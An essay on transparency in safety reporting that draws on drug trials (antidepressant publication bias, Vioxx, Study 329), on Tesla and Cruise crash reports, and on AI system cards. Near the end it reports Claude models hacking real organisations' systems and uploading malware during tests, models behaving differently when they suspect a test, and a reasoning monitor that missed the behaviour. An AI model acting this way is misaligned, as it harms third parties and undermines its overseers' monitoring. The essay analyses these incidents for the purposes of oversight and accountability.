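Tesla's safety claims show why readers need to be able to apply a new definition to old data. Tesla claimed that FSD was ten times safer in July 2025, but only seven times safer in November. Because it had also stopped counting Autopilot by then, the change in method could account for the whole drop, even if FSD had not got worse. Checking this would require recalculating the July figure under the November rules, and only Tesla has the data.

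Regulators can also make records harder to compare across years by changing what companies must report. Lin and colleagues note that California has adopted regulations that go beyond its old disengagement reports, which counted how often a human took over, so anyone comparing companies' records across years has to allow for the change. If a company reported 20 disengagements one year and five incidents of a new kind the next, readers could not convert one count into the other, and the lower number would not show that the company had improved. If companies reported under both systems for a year, readers could at least see how the two relate.

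### Thresholds that rule a capability in or out

Above all, AI developers should fix in advance what a test score will mean. Under the STREAM standard, a developer should state which scores would be strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability ("rule out") and which would be strong evidence that the model has it ("rule in"). It should also state whether it chose these ranges before or after running the test.

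Few tests can both rule out an ability and confirm it. A model that fails an easy test almost certainly lacks the ability, but one that passes may still be useless in a real laboratory. Passing a hard, realistic test is alarming, but failing it is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems, on which science graduates without specialist training score 60%. A model that scores below 60% can't plausibly give expert advice in a laboratory, so the developer treats such a score as ruling out that ability. A score above 60% is only weak evidence of danger, and the developer promises more testing. A reader who sees a score of 72% knows that this test has not ruled out the ability, whatever else the developer writes.

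Developers usually base a verdict on several tests, so STREAM also includes falsification conditions, which are the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. In another invented example, a developer tells the British and American government institutes for AI testing, before it runs the tests, that it will move the model to a higher risk tier if at least three of five conditions hold. Three of them are:

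- the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks
- it raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points
- attackers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time

Suppose the model beats the experts on two benchmarks and raises novices' success by 33 points, attackers succeed 38% of the time, and neither of the other conditions holds. The model stays in the lower tier, but readers can see how close it came. If attackers had succeeded 41% of the time, the developer could not have decided afterwards that the limit should have been 45%. Mowshowitz found this missing from Anthropic's verdict on biological weapons.

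For full marks under STREAM, the developer must state whether it registered these conditions publicly or with a credible third party. Registering with a third party is useful when publishing a threshold would give attackers information.

### Changed policies and tests at AI companies

AI developers set out their main thresholds in safety policies, which they revise often. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies. Google DeepMind and xAI published new versions during the study, so the researchers could compare the old wording with the new.

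Google DeepMind's old policy defined its threshold for models that speed up AI research as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new version changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Dropping the number makes the threshold vaguer, but dropping the years may matter more, because the company could now choose which years to compare against. Suppose progress ran at a rate of 1 from 2020 to 2024, 1.6 in 2025 and 2.2 in 2026. Research in 2026 would be 2.2 times as fast as in 2020–2024, which is above the old policy's example of 2x, but only about 1.4 times as fast as in 2025.

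In the same revision, Google DeepMind merged two thresholds for hacking ability into one and changed "will" to "may" in its promise to update its safety arguments. xAI made similar changes between February and August 2025. It dropped a commitment to have outside testers try to break its safeguards, and it replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases with a statement that it "may" notify them.

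Stelling and colleagues found no change log or clear justification for these revisions. They caution that a company may strengthen its internal procedures while simplifying its public ones, so weaker wording doesn't prove weaker safety. But a reader who has only the two versions can't tell whether safety has weakened, and has to compare them line by line just to find the changes.

Anthropic was more open about a bigger change. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally and explained at length why it thought the change was right. Many people strongly disagreed, but they could see what had changed and respond to the reasons, which is hard when a company changes "will" to "may" without comment. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act now requires every large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish a justification within 30 days.

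Developers have a somewhat better record of disclosing changes to individual tests. In its 2025 card for o3, OpenAI said it had changed ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, from multiple choice to written answers to "make the evaluation harder and more realistic". Without that note, someone comparing o3's score with an older model's multiple-choice score might have concluded that the newer model was worse at biology.

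Anthropic went further in its September 2026 card by reporting two earlier models' scores on both the old and updated versions of its virology exam. These show that changing the version moves a score by three or four points in either direction, so a gap of that size between scores on different versions means very little.

### How twelve failures can become four

An invented example shows how much the definition of a failure matters. In spring, a developer gives its model 1,000 tasks on a computer and counts a failure whenever the model does something the user did not authorise. It records 12 failures. In autumn, the developer tests a new model on the same tasks but counts only unauthorised actions that cause lasting damage, such as deleting a file with no backup. It records four, and announces that failures have fallen by two-thirds.

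Both counts are accurate, and the new definition may even be better, since a deleted file matters more than an unnecessary web search. The problem appears only when someone applies both definitions to both models:

| Definition of failure | Spring model | Autumn model |
|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised action | 12 | 12 |
| Unauthorised action causing lasting damage | 4 | 4 |

The new model is no better than the old one on either measure. The apparent improvement comes entirely from comparing the top left cell with the bottom right one.

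The other two cells take different amounts of work to fill in. Every failure under the narrow definition is also a failure under the broad one, so for the spring model the developer only has to reread the 12 failures and count those that did lasting damage. For the autumn model it has to check the other 996 runs for unauthorised actions it had ignored. An autograder could check those runs overnight if the developer kept the transcripts. If the developer deleted the spring transcripts and retired the spring model, nobody could fill in the bottom left cell.

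A developer that can't fill in all four cells should say that the two figures are not comparable and should not claim that failures fell.

### Revising measures in a young field

AI developers have good reasons to keep changing their tests. A test can't distinguish between new models once they all score near the maximum. Testers find mistakes in the questions, and attackers invent new methods after the test is written. A developer bound to its original definitions would eventually publish scores it knew were useless. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that flexible policies may suit companies that are still learning how to manage AI risks.

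This is a strong argument against forbidding changes, which hardly anyone wants to do. Investigators who follow CONSORT can change any outcome if they report the change and the reason. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a developer may reinterpret its results after registering a plan, as long as it acknowledges this. A change log entry needs only the date, the old and new definitions, the reason, and the effect on the last published figure. The first four take a few minutes to write. The effect can take longer to work out, but a developer should probably know it before announcing a trend.

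Repeating a study with human volunteers costs much more than running an old multiple-choice exam on one more model. When the scoring rules for a volunteer study change, the developer should therefore rescore the work that earlier volunteers produced.

Readers also need to know what results the developer had already seen when it made a change, because a developer could raise a threshold after seeing a bad result and still record the change accurately. In a blinded trial, the investigators don't learn which treatment did better until the end. But AI developers test unfinished versions of a model for weeks, so they often have a good idea of the final score before they set the threshold.

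Developers could publish the date they set each threshold and the scores they had by then. If a developer set its limit at 70% when the latest unfinished version of its model had already scored 65%, readers would know not to be very impressed by a final score of 68%.

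## Tests and events that were left out

Publishing the scores a developer has already seen helps only if the developer publishes all of them. Suppose a developer runs ten safety tests, its model fails four, and the system card reports only the six it passed. An outsider who reran those six tests would confirm every figure in the card but still have a false picture of the model, because she has no way of knowing about the other four.

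Results can go missing in three ways:

- a company leaves out a whole test, such as a drug trial that it never publishes
- it reports the test but leaves out some of the patients, runs or results
- a failure happens and nobody records it

A company could list the trials it hasn't published and the patients it has left out, because it knows about them. If nobody at the company recorded a crash, it may not know the crash happened, and outsiders have to look elsewhere, such as in police files.

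### Antidepressant trials that nobody published

To find missing trials, someone needs a list to compare the reported trials against, preferably one made before the results came in. The US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), keeps such a list. A company must register every trial it intends to use in an application to sell a drug, along with the planned analysis, and later submit the results and raw data.

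In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004 with the medical journals. The reviews covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients, and the researchers looked for a journal article on each trial. When they found none, they asked the drug company, by certified letter if necessary.

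| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read all 51 articles would have seen 48 of the trials, or 94%, reported as positive. The FDA judged only 51% of the 74 trials positive. Size doesn't explain which trials went unpublished, since the median was 146 patients in the unpublished trials and 153 in the published ones.

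The 11 articles in the second column that conflict with the FDA are cases of outcome switching. In each trial, the drug failed on the planned main outcome. Nine of the articles left that result out, and two gave it less prominence than a more favorable one.

Missing trials also made the drugs look more effective. Turner and colleagues found that the drugs beat placebo by 0.41 standard deviations in the journals but by 0.31 in the FDA's files on all 74 trials. The FDA's figures for just the published trials give 0.37, so roughly 0.06 of the gap comes from trials that nobody published and 0.04 from the way the articles reported the rest.

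Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. AI developers publish their own system cards, so rejection by a journal cannot explain why a test or event is missing from one.

### Heart attacks after the cut-off date

In November 2000, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published VIGOR, a trial of Merck's painkiller Vioxx in more than 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. *Reporting bias in medical research* recounts that patients on Vioxx had fewer serious stomach problems than those on naproxen, an older drug, but more heart attacks. The investigators suggested that this was because naproxen protects the heart.

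Five years later, the journal's editors disclosed in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that three heart attacks were missing from the article, all in patients on Vioxx. The article had given only percentages, so the editors published the counts.

| Patients | Heart attacks on Vioxx | Heart attacks on naproxen | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without the three | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) |
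| All, with the three | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| No medical need for aspirin, without the three | 9 | 4 | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) |
| No medical need for aspirin, with the three | 12 | 4 | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

The overall result was alarming with or without the three missing heart attacks. But the investigators had also concluded that the extra risk differed between patients who needed aspirin and those who did not. All three missing heart attacks were among patients who did not need aspirin, and Curfman and colleagues call the investigators' conclusion misleading.

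Merck replied that the three heart attacks happened after a "pre-specified cut-off date", according to CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal. Fixing a cut-off in advance is normally good practice. This one left out about 14% of the time that patients spent on Vioxx and 15% of their heart attacks, so it did not remove an unusually bad period. The paper was at fault for not including a sentence to tell readers about later heart attacks that some of its authors already knew of. CONSORT now requires trial reports to give the follow-up dates for both benefits and harms.

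Merck had told the FDA about the three cases in August 2000, before the article came out, and the FDA posted a review with all 20 in February 2001, as a *CMAJ* timeline shows. In a reply to a critical *BMJ* article, *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, a Merck lawyer pointed out that the company also presented the later data at a public FDA hearing that month. The editors of the journal that published the original article learned of the extra cases in 2001 but assumed the authors had heard of them too late to include them.

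That assumption proved wrong in November 2005, when a lawsuit against Merck brought out a memo dated July 5, 2000, showing that at least two of the authors had known about the three heart attacks four and a half months before publication. The editors also found, from a computer diskette, that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before submitting it. James Wright, a critic of the drug and an expert witness for law firms in the Vioxx cases, told CMAJ that the journal should have acted in 2001. He has a point, because anyone could have compared the two counts for nearly five years, during which the article carried no warning and Merck withdrew Vioxx.

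Investigators also left out later results from a trial of celecoxib, a similar painkiller. Their article reported fewer ulcers after six months of treatment, although they already had the 12-month data, which showed no advantage. An article on Advantage, another Merck trial of Vioxx, omitted some patients' deaths. Its first author, Jeffrey Lisse, said that Merck ran the trial and wrote the first draft, and that he "went with the cardiovascular data that was presented to me" (quoted in *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*). The person who signs a safety report may therefore not know what is missing from it.

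### Crashes that destroy the transmitter

Tesla builds its crash statistics from data that its cars send automatically. When a car detects a crash, usually because an airbag goes off, it transmits a record to Tesla over the mobile network. If the crash destroys the transmitter, Tesla receives nothing. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla says this happened. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that poor reception and damage to the communication system can affect which events it captures, as the senators noted in the letter published by the Office of Senator Markey.

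How much this distorts a safety claim depends on what the crash rate is compared with. If Tesla misses one in ten major collisions, and misses them equally often with FSD on and off, the comparison between Teslas is unaffected. But the US average comes from federal crash data, which don't depend on a car's transmitter, so a true ratio of 6.3 against that average would appear as 7. That error is much smaller than the factor of about three that comes from comparing crashes where an airbag deployed with crashes where a vehicle was towed.

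The error could be far larger for deaths, because the worst crashes are the most likely to destroy the transmitter. Koopman suggests that Tesla could get a better count from lawsuits against it and from its own insurance business. A robotaxi company is less likely to miss a severe crash, because it owns the cars and would notice if one went missing.

Drug regulators have a similar problem once a drug is on sale, because they depend heavily on voluntary reports from patients and doctors. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* cites an estimate that such systems miss more than 90% of serious adverse reactions. A low number of reports is therefore very weak evidence that a drug is safe.

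### Crash reports that came months late

In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an inquiry into Tesla crash reports that had arrived several months or more after the crashes. The Standing General Order in force at the time required Tesla to submit most of these reports within one or five days of learning of the crash. Tesla sent many of the late reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. It attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

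NHTSA's first letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), lists 123 suspect reports. A separate notice about FSD in poor visibility (NHTSA, 2026) describes a fatal crash on November 28, 2023, which Tesla reported seven months later, on June 27, 2024.

Late reports make recent months look safer than they were. If a fleet crashes 30 times a month and a third of the reports arrive six months late, each of the latest six months will show only 20 crashes. Whenever someone downloads the data, crashes will appear to have recently fallen by a third. Comparing the date of each crash with the date of its report would reveal the delay, but it wouldn't reveal crashes that were never reported.

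In a revised letter in October 2025, NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people. The *Independent*, a British newspaper, had described the crash, which Tesla blamed on a drunk driver. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had finished going through "older data", meaning records that its systems should have flagged as crashes but didn't.

Under the reporting rule, the deadline runs from when the company learns of a crash, so if a transmitter fails, the deadline may not start until a customer complains or a lawyer writes. NHTSA's question about faulty communication parts excludes parts damaged in the crash, but NHTSA also asks what Tesla does with complaints and lawsuits that its own data don't confirm. Tesla's answer to that second question could show how many severe crashes the automatic system misses.

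Outsiders may not get to see the answer. With its initial response, Tesla submitted a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), dated November 21, asking NHTSA to keep the marked parts secret. NHTSA does not appear to have published any conclusion since, so the public still can't tell whether the fix worked or how many reports are missing.

### What an AI developer can leave out

An AI developer has more chances than a drug company to choose which results to report. It can run a test in an afternoon, repeat it on every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training), and test several variants of the finished model.

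Suppose a model is unsafe and should fail all 20 of a developer's tests, but each test has a 5% chance of passing it by mistake. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The developer could publish that one pass and correctly state that the test is wrong only 5% of the time. A reader who saw all 20 results would not be misled, because 19 of them were failures. Real tests of the same model tend to err together, so the true chance of at least one false pass is probably below 64%, but it is above 5% unless the tests always err together.

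Choosing among variants has a similar effect. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Singh and colleagues found that companies had tested multiple variants on general benchmarks. In the most extreme case, Meta privately tried 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores vary independently, the best score will on average be about two standard errors too high, or about six points on a test with a standard error of three points. On a test of dangerous abilities, a developer could understate the danger by the same amount by publishing the lowest score.

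A developer can try 27 variants and release the best, as long as it tests that variant again, ideally on new questions, and publishes the second score.

Leaving out results from earlier checkpoints can hide a reason to question the final model's results. Suppose one checkpoint tries to disable its monitoring in 8 of 200 runs, and after more training the final model does so in none. The final result is accurate, but a reader who knew about the earlier one would ask what the developer did in between, because training on scenarios much like the test could have removed the behaviour from the test and left it elsewhere.

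Nobody knows how often AI developers leave out unwelcome safety results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on benchmark reporting. It covers about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations' results on the same measure could be compared, the results differed by more than 5%.

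These differences don't prove that anyone picked favourable results, because the 5% threshold doesn't account for chance and the organisations may have used different setups. Developers were also the sole source for only 0.8% of safety results in the collection, compared with 15.1% of results for models acting as agents. Still, a second organisation rarely reports a result for the same test, and Reuel and colleagues found no links to plans registered in advance for any of the benchmarks. Their collection also contains only published results. Nothing like the FDA's files exists for AI, so researchers can't yet do what Turner and colleagues did for antidepressants.

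### A numbered list and a flow diagram

The STREAM standard would not close this gap. Its summary checklist has many items about how to report each test but none about which tests the developer ran and left out, so a developer could describe six tests perfectly and omit four others.

To show which tests were left out, a disclosure needs a numbered list of every test the developer planned, ran, dropped or reported. Each entry needs a permanent number, the date the developer planned the test, every checkpoint and variant it ran on, what happened to the test, and the reason if no result was published. Because the numbers are permanent, a reader who sees tests 22 and 24 but not 23 can ask about the missing test.

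CONSORT requires something similar for patients, a flow diagram that shows how many were left in each group at each stage and why the others dropped out or were excluded. An AI developer could draw one for its tests. Here is an example with invented numbers, read from top to bottom:

| Stage | Tests | What changed, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Planned before testing began | 40 | |
| Planned in total | 46 | 6 added after an early checkpoint misbehaved |
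| Run | 41 | 5 not run: 3 had broken software, 2 ran out of time |
| Gave a valid result | 37 | 4 dropped: 3 had wrong answer keys, 1 had leaked into the training data |
| Published | 31 | 6 unpublished: 5 contained dangerous biology, 1 has no stated reason |

Suppose the model passed 30 of the 31 published tests, which looks like a nearly perfect record without the diagram. The diagram shows that another 15 tests have no published result, and it gives a plausible reason for most of them. A reader would want to ask about the unexplained one and the two that ran out of time, especially if either of those two covered a serious risk.

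Each test also needs its own smaller diagram, because individual runs can be missing too. Say the developer planned 1,000 runs of test 12. Forty never started because a server failed, and the developer excluded another 60 because the model hit a time limit. Of the 900 scored runs, 27 were failures, a rate of 3%. If all 60 excluded runs had been failures too, the rate would be 87 out of 960, or about 9%. The server probably failed at random, but a model may hit a time limit because it is doing something it shouldn't. The developer should read those 60 transcripts before excluding them.

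Engineers run many quick checks during training, and listing them all would make the important tests hard to find. A workable rule might require the developer to list every test that was in the safety plan, was run on a version the developer considered releasing, or was used in the release decision. Some test names could help an attacker, but the developer can list those tests by a number and a general category instead.

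A complete list would include some embarrassing results. If a safe model has a 5% chance of wrongly failing each of 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false failure is 64%. Developers may reasonably fear headlines about such failures. If readers treat every failure as a scandal, developers will have a strong reason to leave results out.

### Who could catch a false list

A developer can also leave a test off its list, so outsiders need other records to check the list against. Before Turner and colleagues used the FDA's files, other researchers had found missing trials through registries, funding agencies, surveys of authors and the ethics boards that approve research on people. Outsiders can find evidence of crashes in police files, insurance claims, lawsuits and newspapers.

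AI tests leave fewer outside records, but there are some. A developer can deposit its plan with an outside body before testing begins. The owner of a private test knows which companies asked to use it, and contractors have invoices for their work. Last year's system card shows which tests the developer used to report, so readers can ask why one is missing from the new card.

Outside testers' own reports are probably the most useful source for finding omitted tests. SecureBio published results for two unfinished versions of GPT-5.5, so if OpenAI issued a list of tests that mentioned only one version, anybody could see that the other was missing. This works only if the tester can publish without the developer's approval.

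None of these records would reveal a test that a developer ran on its own computers, with its own questions, and told nobody about. Uncovering such a test would take a leak or a court order, and in the Vioxx case the memo was more than five years old when it came out.

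## Examples of failures

Even if a company lists every test and counts every failure, readers may still not know what went wrong. Suppose two robotaxi fleets each hit one fixed object per 100,000 miles. In the first fleet, the software fails to detect trailers that stick out into the road. In the second, cars get stuck and remote staff drive them into fences while trying to free them. The first company needs to fix its software, while the second needs to train its staff or stop them from driving the cars remotely.

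A short description of each crash would let a reader tell these fleets apart. It would also show how bad each crash was, since "minor injury" can mean a bruise or a trip to hospital, and whether the company had categorized it correctly. Nobody can check the categories from a rate, because the company sorts the crashes before it counts them.

### Seventeen robotaxi crashes, before and after

A crash report under NHTSA's Standing General Order has coded fields, such as the month, city, speed and object struck, and a narrative in which the company describes the crash. Until May 2026, Tesla redacted every narrative about its robotaxis as confidential business information. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, every other company reporting automated-vehicle crashes gave detailed accounts.

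Journalists had to work from the coded fields. In January 2026, Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* listed nine crashes with entries such as "Collision with cyclist". Fortune (2026) reported a few more in February, including a collision with a heavy truck at 4 mph. Readers could count the crashes, see that most happened at low speed, and estimate the disputed crash rate for Austin. They could rarely tell who had hit whom, so critics could blame Tesla's software and supporters could blame other drivers.

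In May, Tesla refiled its old reports with all 17 narratives readable. The table matches some of the narratives to the coded fields by date, speed and object.

| Coded fields | What the narrative added |
|---|---|
| Cyclist, September 2025 | A pedicab clipped the mirror of a Tesla waiting at a red light |
| Rear collision while backing, 6 mph, September 2025 | The other car was backing, and the Tesla was driving forward |
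| 18 mph, October 2025 | The Tesla's mirror hit a trailer hitch that stuck out into the street |
| Heavy truck, 4 mph, January 2026 | The Tesla's mirror hit the bed of a parked tow truck |
| Fixed object, 8 mph, minor injury, July 2025 | A remote operator drove the Tesla over a kerb and into a metal fence |

Electrek concluded that most of the crashes were not the software's fault. That is right, though the number of crashes attributed to Tesla depends on whether one includes those caused by its remote operators. In eight of the 17 crashes, another road user hit the Tesla, usually from behind. In five, the car hit something stationary, such as a chain or a pole, while the software was driving. Remote operators caused two. The other two involved a dog that ran into the road and a punctured tyre. An engineer working on the software would study the five, but a passenger has reason to care about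 all seven crashes in which the car hit something while Tesla's software or staff were driving.

In two Tesla Robotaxi crashes, a safety monitor in the car asked for help, and a remote operator took over and drove into an obstacle. The first car hit a fence, and the second hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026) reports that Tesla had told lawmakers a few months earlier that it lets remote operators drive its cars at under 10 mph.

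By November, Motorhead had found that a remote operator was driving in five of Tesla's 43 robotaxi crashes. Tesla had coded its automated system as engaged in all five, and in two of them only the narrative mentioned a remote operator. Blaming the software for all 43 crashes would therefore have been wrong in at least five cases. Motorhead also checked more than 2,700 reports from the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox and found no crashes in which a remote operator was driving. It could make this comparison only because Waymo and Zoox publish their narratives.

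These texts don't show how risky remote driving is. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), about the third such crash, says that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision. That is true by definition, because companies don't file crash reports about interventions that go well. Tesla doesn't publish how often its remote operators take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often those takeovers end in a crash.

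Narratives let readers check the coded fields. In a June 2026 report, Tesla wrote that its car had stopped before an SUV reversed into it, but coded the Tesla as "Backing", so one of the two must be wrong. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* covers a September crash in Dallas that Tesla coded as hitting a fixed object and causing a minor injury with hospitalisation. According to the narrative, the car drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and one rider "alleged they sought medical care". The injury may have been real, but readers who saw only the codes would probably have imagined that the car had hit a wall or post and that an ambulance had taken the rider to hospital.

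### Fatal crashes that Tesla still redacts

Tesla's release covered its robotaxis, but its driver assistance systems for private cars account for far more crashes, nearly 4,000 since the order began, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. As of October 2026, Tesla was still redacting almost every narrative in its reports on these crashes, along with the software version and whether the road was within the system's operational design domain. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives. In the letter published by Senator Markey's office, the two senators asked NHTSA why it allows Tesla's redactions.

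For each crash, the place, month, time, model and speed remain public. Electrek used these details to match nine fatal crashes to local news stories, none of which had mentioned driver assistance. In two of these crashes, in Florida and Arizona, a Tesla was standing still in a live motorway lane when another vehicle hit it from behind. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped.

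The car may have stopped for several reasons. The system may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, which would be a defect. It may have stopped on purpose because the driver had stopped responding, which would raise the question of whether it should have pulled over first. Or the driver may have stopped the car. The coded fields are the same in each case (driver assistance engaged, 0 mph, one death), but Tesla could tell readers which one applies in a few sentences. The software version would help readers work out whether later cars have the same problem.

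Electrek matched the crashes carefully, but its method can find only those that the local press covered and that don't closely resemble others in the data. The nine matches are therefore good evidence of what Tesla's redactions hide in particular cases, but they don't reliably show what its fatal crashes are usually like.

### The part that Cruise left out

A company can leave the worst part out of its published account of an incident. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

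The next day Cruise sent NHTSA a report that described the first collision and the impact but left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Cruise staff had played a video of the crash for officials without pointing out the dragging, and connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency.

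If a report leaves out the dragging, the crash looks like one that a human driver caused and the robotaxi could hardly have avoided. The dragging also revealed a software fault that could injure someone else, since every car in the fleet ran similar software. Cruise recalled 950 cars that November to fix the fault. A table of crashes would list one collision with a pedestrian and one serious injury, whether or not the dragging was disclosed.

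California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $112,500 to the state's Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA, in addition to a $500,000 criminal fine for its false report. These sums are tiny compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits harmed the company much more, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

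### Patient narratives and Study 329

Under ICH E3, an international guideline from 1995, a drug company's clinical study report should include a short narrative for each death, each other serious adverse event, and any other event of special clinical importance. The company describes the patient, the event, its timing relative to the doses, relevant laboratory results, how doctors treated the patient, and whether they stopped the drug. It also gives both the investigator's opinion and its own on whether the drug caused the event, so a reader can see if the two disagree. The company may shorten or omit narratives for events clearly unrelated to the drug, and it has some discretion in deciding which events those are.

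To count side effects in a large trial, the sponsor also has to translate the investigators' words into standard terms. "Dizzy" and "the room was spinning" might both become "vertigo". But a term that is too broad or too mild can hide a serious harm.

In the 1990s, SmithKline Beecham (now part of GSK) tested the antidepressant paroxetine in 275 adolescents with major depression, in a trial known as Study 329. The 2001 journal article called the drug "generally well tolerated and effective". It listed five cases of "emotional lability", a term that suggests mood swings, among the serious adverse events in patients taking paroxetine. It mentioned suicidal thoughts and gestures only in brackets, as examples of what the term covered.

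In *Restoring Study 329* (2015), Joanna Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the paroxetine trial using its clinical study report and the forms on which investigators had recorded each patient's progress. They found suicidal or self-injurious behaviour in 11 of the 93 patients on paroxetine, and far less on placebo. They also found that the drug worked no better than placebo. Most of the evidence that changed the safety verdict was already in the company's files, but it was under milder labels or missing from the summary tables.

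The forms ran to about 77,000 pages, which the researchers could view only through a slow remote system. They read about a third of the pages, covering 85 patients who had left the trial early and eight others whom they already knew to have become suicidal. This is a sensible way to look for hidden harms, because patients who do badly often drop out. But it doesn't show how often the company mislabelled events among the remaining patients, so the count of 11 may be too low. Relabelling also requires judgement, and another psychiatrist might dispute one or two of the 11, which would be impossible with only the journal article's five cases of "emotional lability".

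### Transcripts in system cards and incident reports

AI developers have better evidence about failures than either industry, because a transcript records everything the model wrote and every action it took. Nobody has to reconstruct the event from memory. But developers usually publish short excerpts from a few transcripts, and their reasons for choosing them vary.

Anthropic clearly explains in a post on its Alignment Science Blog how it selects case studies. Its researchers invent workplaces in which an AI agent could do harm, run models in them, and read the transcripts. When a transcript contains "compelling evidence" of harmful behaviour, they present it as a case study. Cases chosen this way can show that a model is capable of the behaviour, but not how often it happens. They also look more typical than they are because the researchers search for harmful behaviour.

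Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 has the reverse problem, a percentage that needs examples. In 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. A model that suspects a test might refuse a harmful request it would otherwise have helped with, or it might skip a tedious step. Twenty or thirty transcripts drawn at random from the 43% would give readers a rough idea of which is more common.

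Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, in which they mostly called their surroundings simulated.

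By September, Anthropic had studied the same transcripts more closely and changed its mind. It ran an experiment on Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the systems were real in about 1% of its steps. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the assigned task, and admits that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

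Both accounts described the same events, but Anthropic had moved them from one category to another, much as Le Noury and colleagues did with the cases of "emotional lability". An outsider who had only a count of "operational failures" would have had no reason to question the first account.

The September account also shows that a single transcript is weak evidence of how a model behaves. In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped its attack on its own once it identified the target as real. Researchers later reran that model from earlier points in the transcript, and it continued the attack in most reruns, so the original stop may have been luck.

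An example can also prompt developers to measure a rate that nobody had thought to measure. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic later simulated the incident, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing its greater uncertainty after recent incidents of this kind.

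### How Anthropic searched for more incidents

The September account makes it fairly clear how Anthropic chose its examples. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents. That scan missed some runs that also had internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident among them while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

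If the search was good, Anthropic has described every incident of this kind, which is much more informative than four cases chosen because they were interesting. The search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. But a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), and incidents that earlier searches had found were probably easier to find than average. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning and found that it would not have caught what Mythos 5 did. The model's reasoning treated its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. An AI reviewer could make the same mistake in a search.

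Dividing four incidents by 481 million transcripts would give a tiny but meaningless rate, because most of those transcripts didn't come from a misconfigured hacking test.

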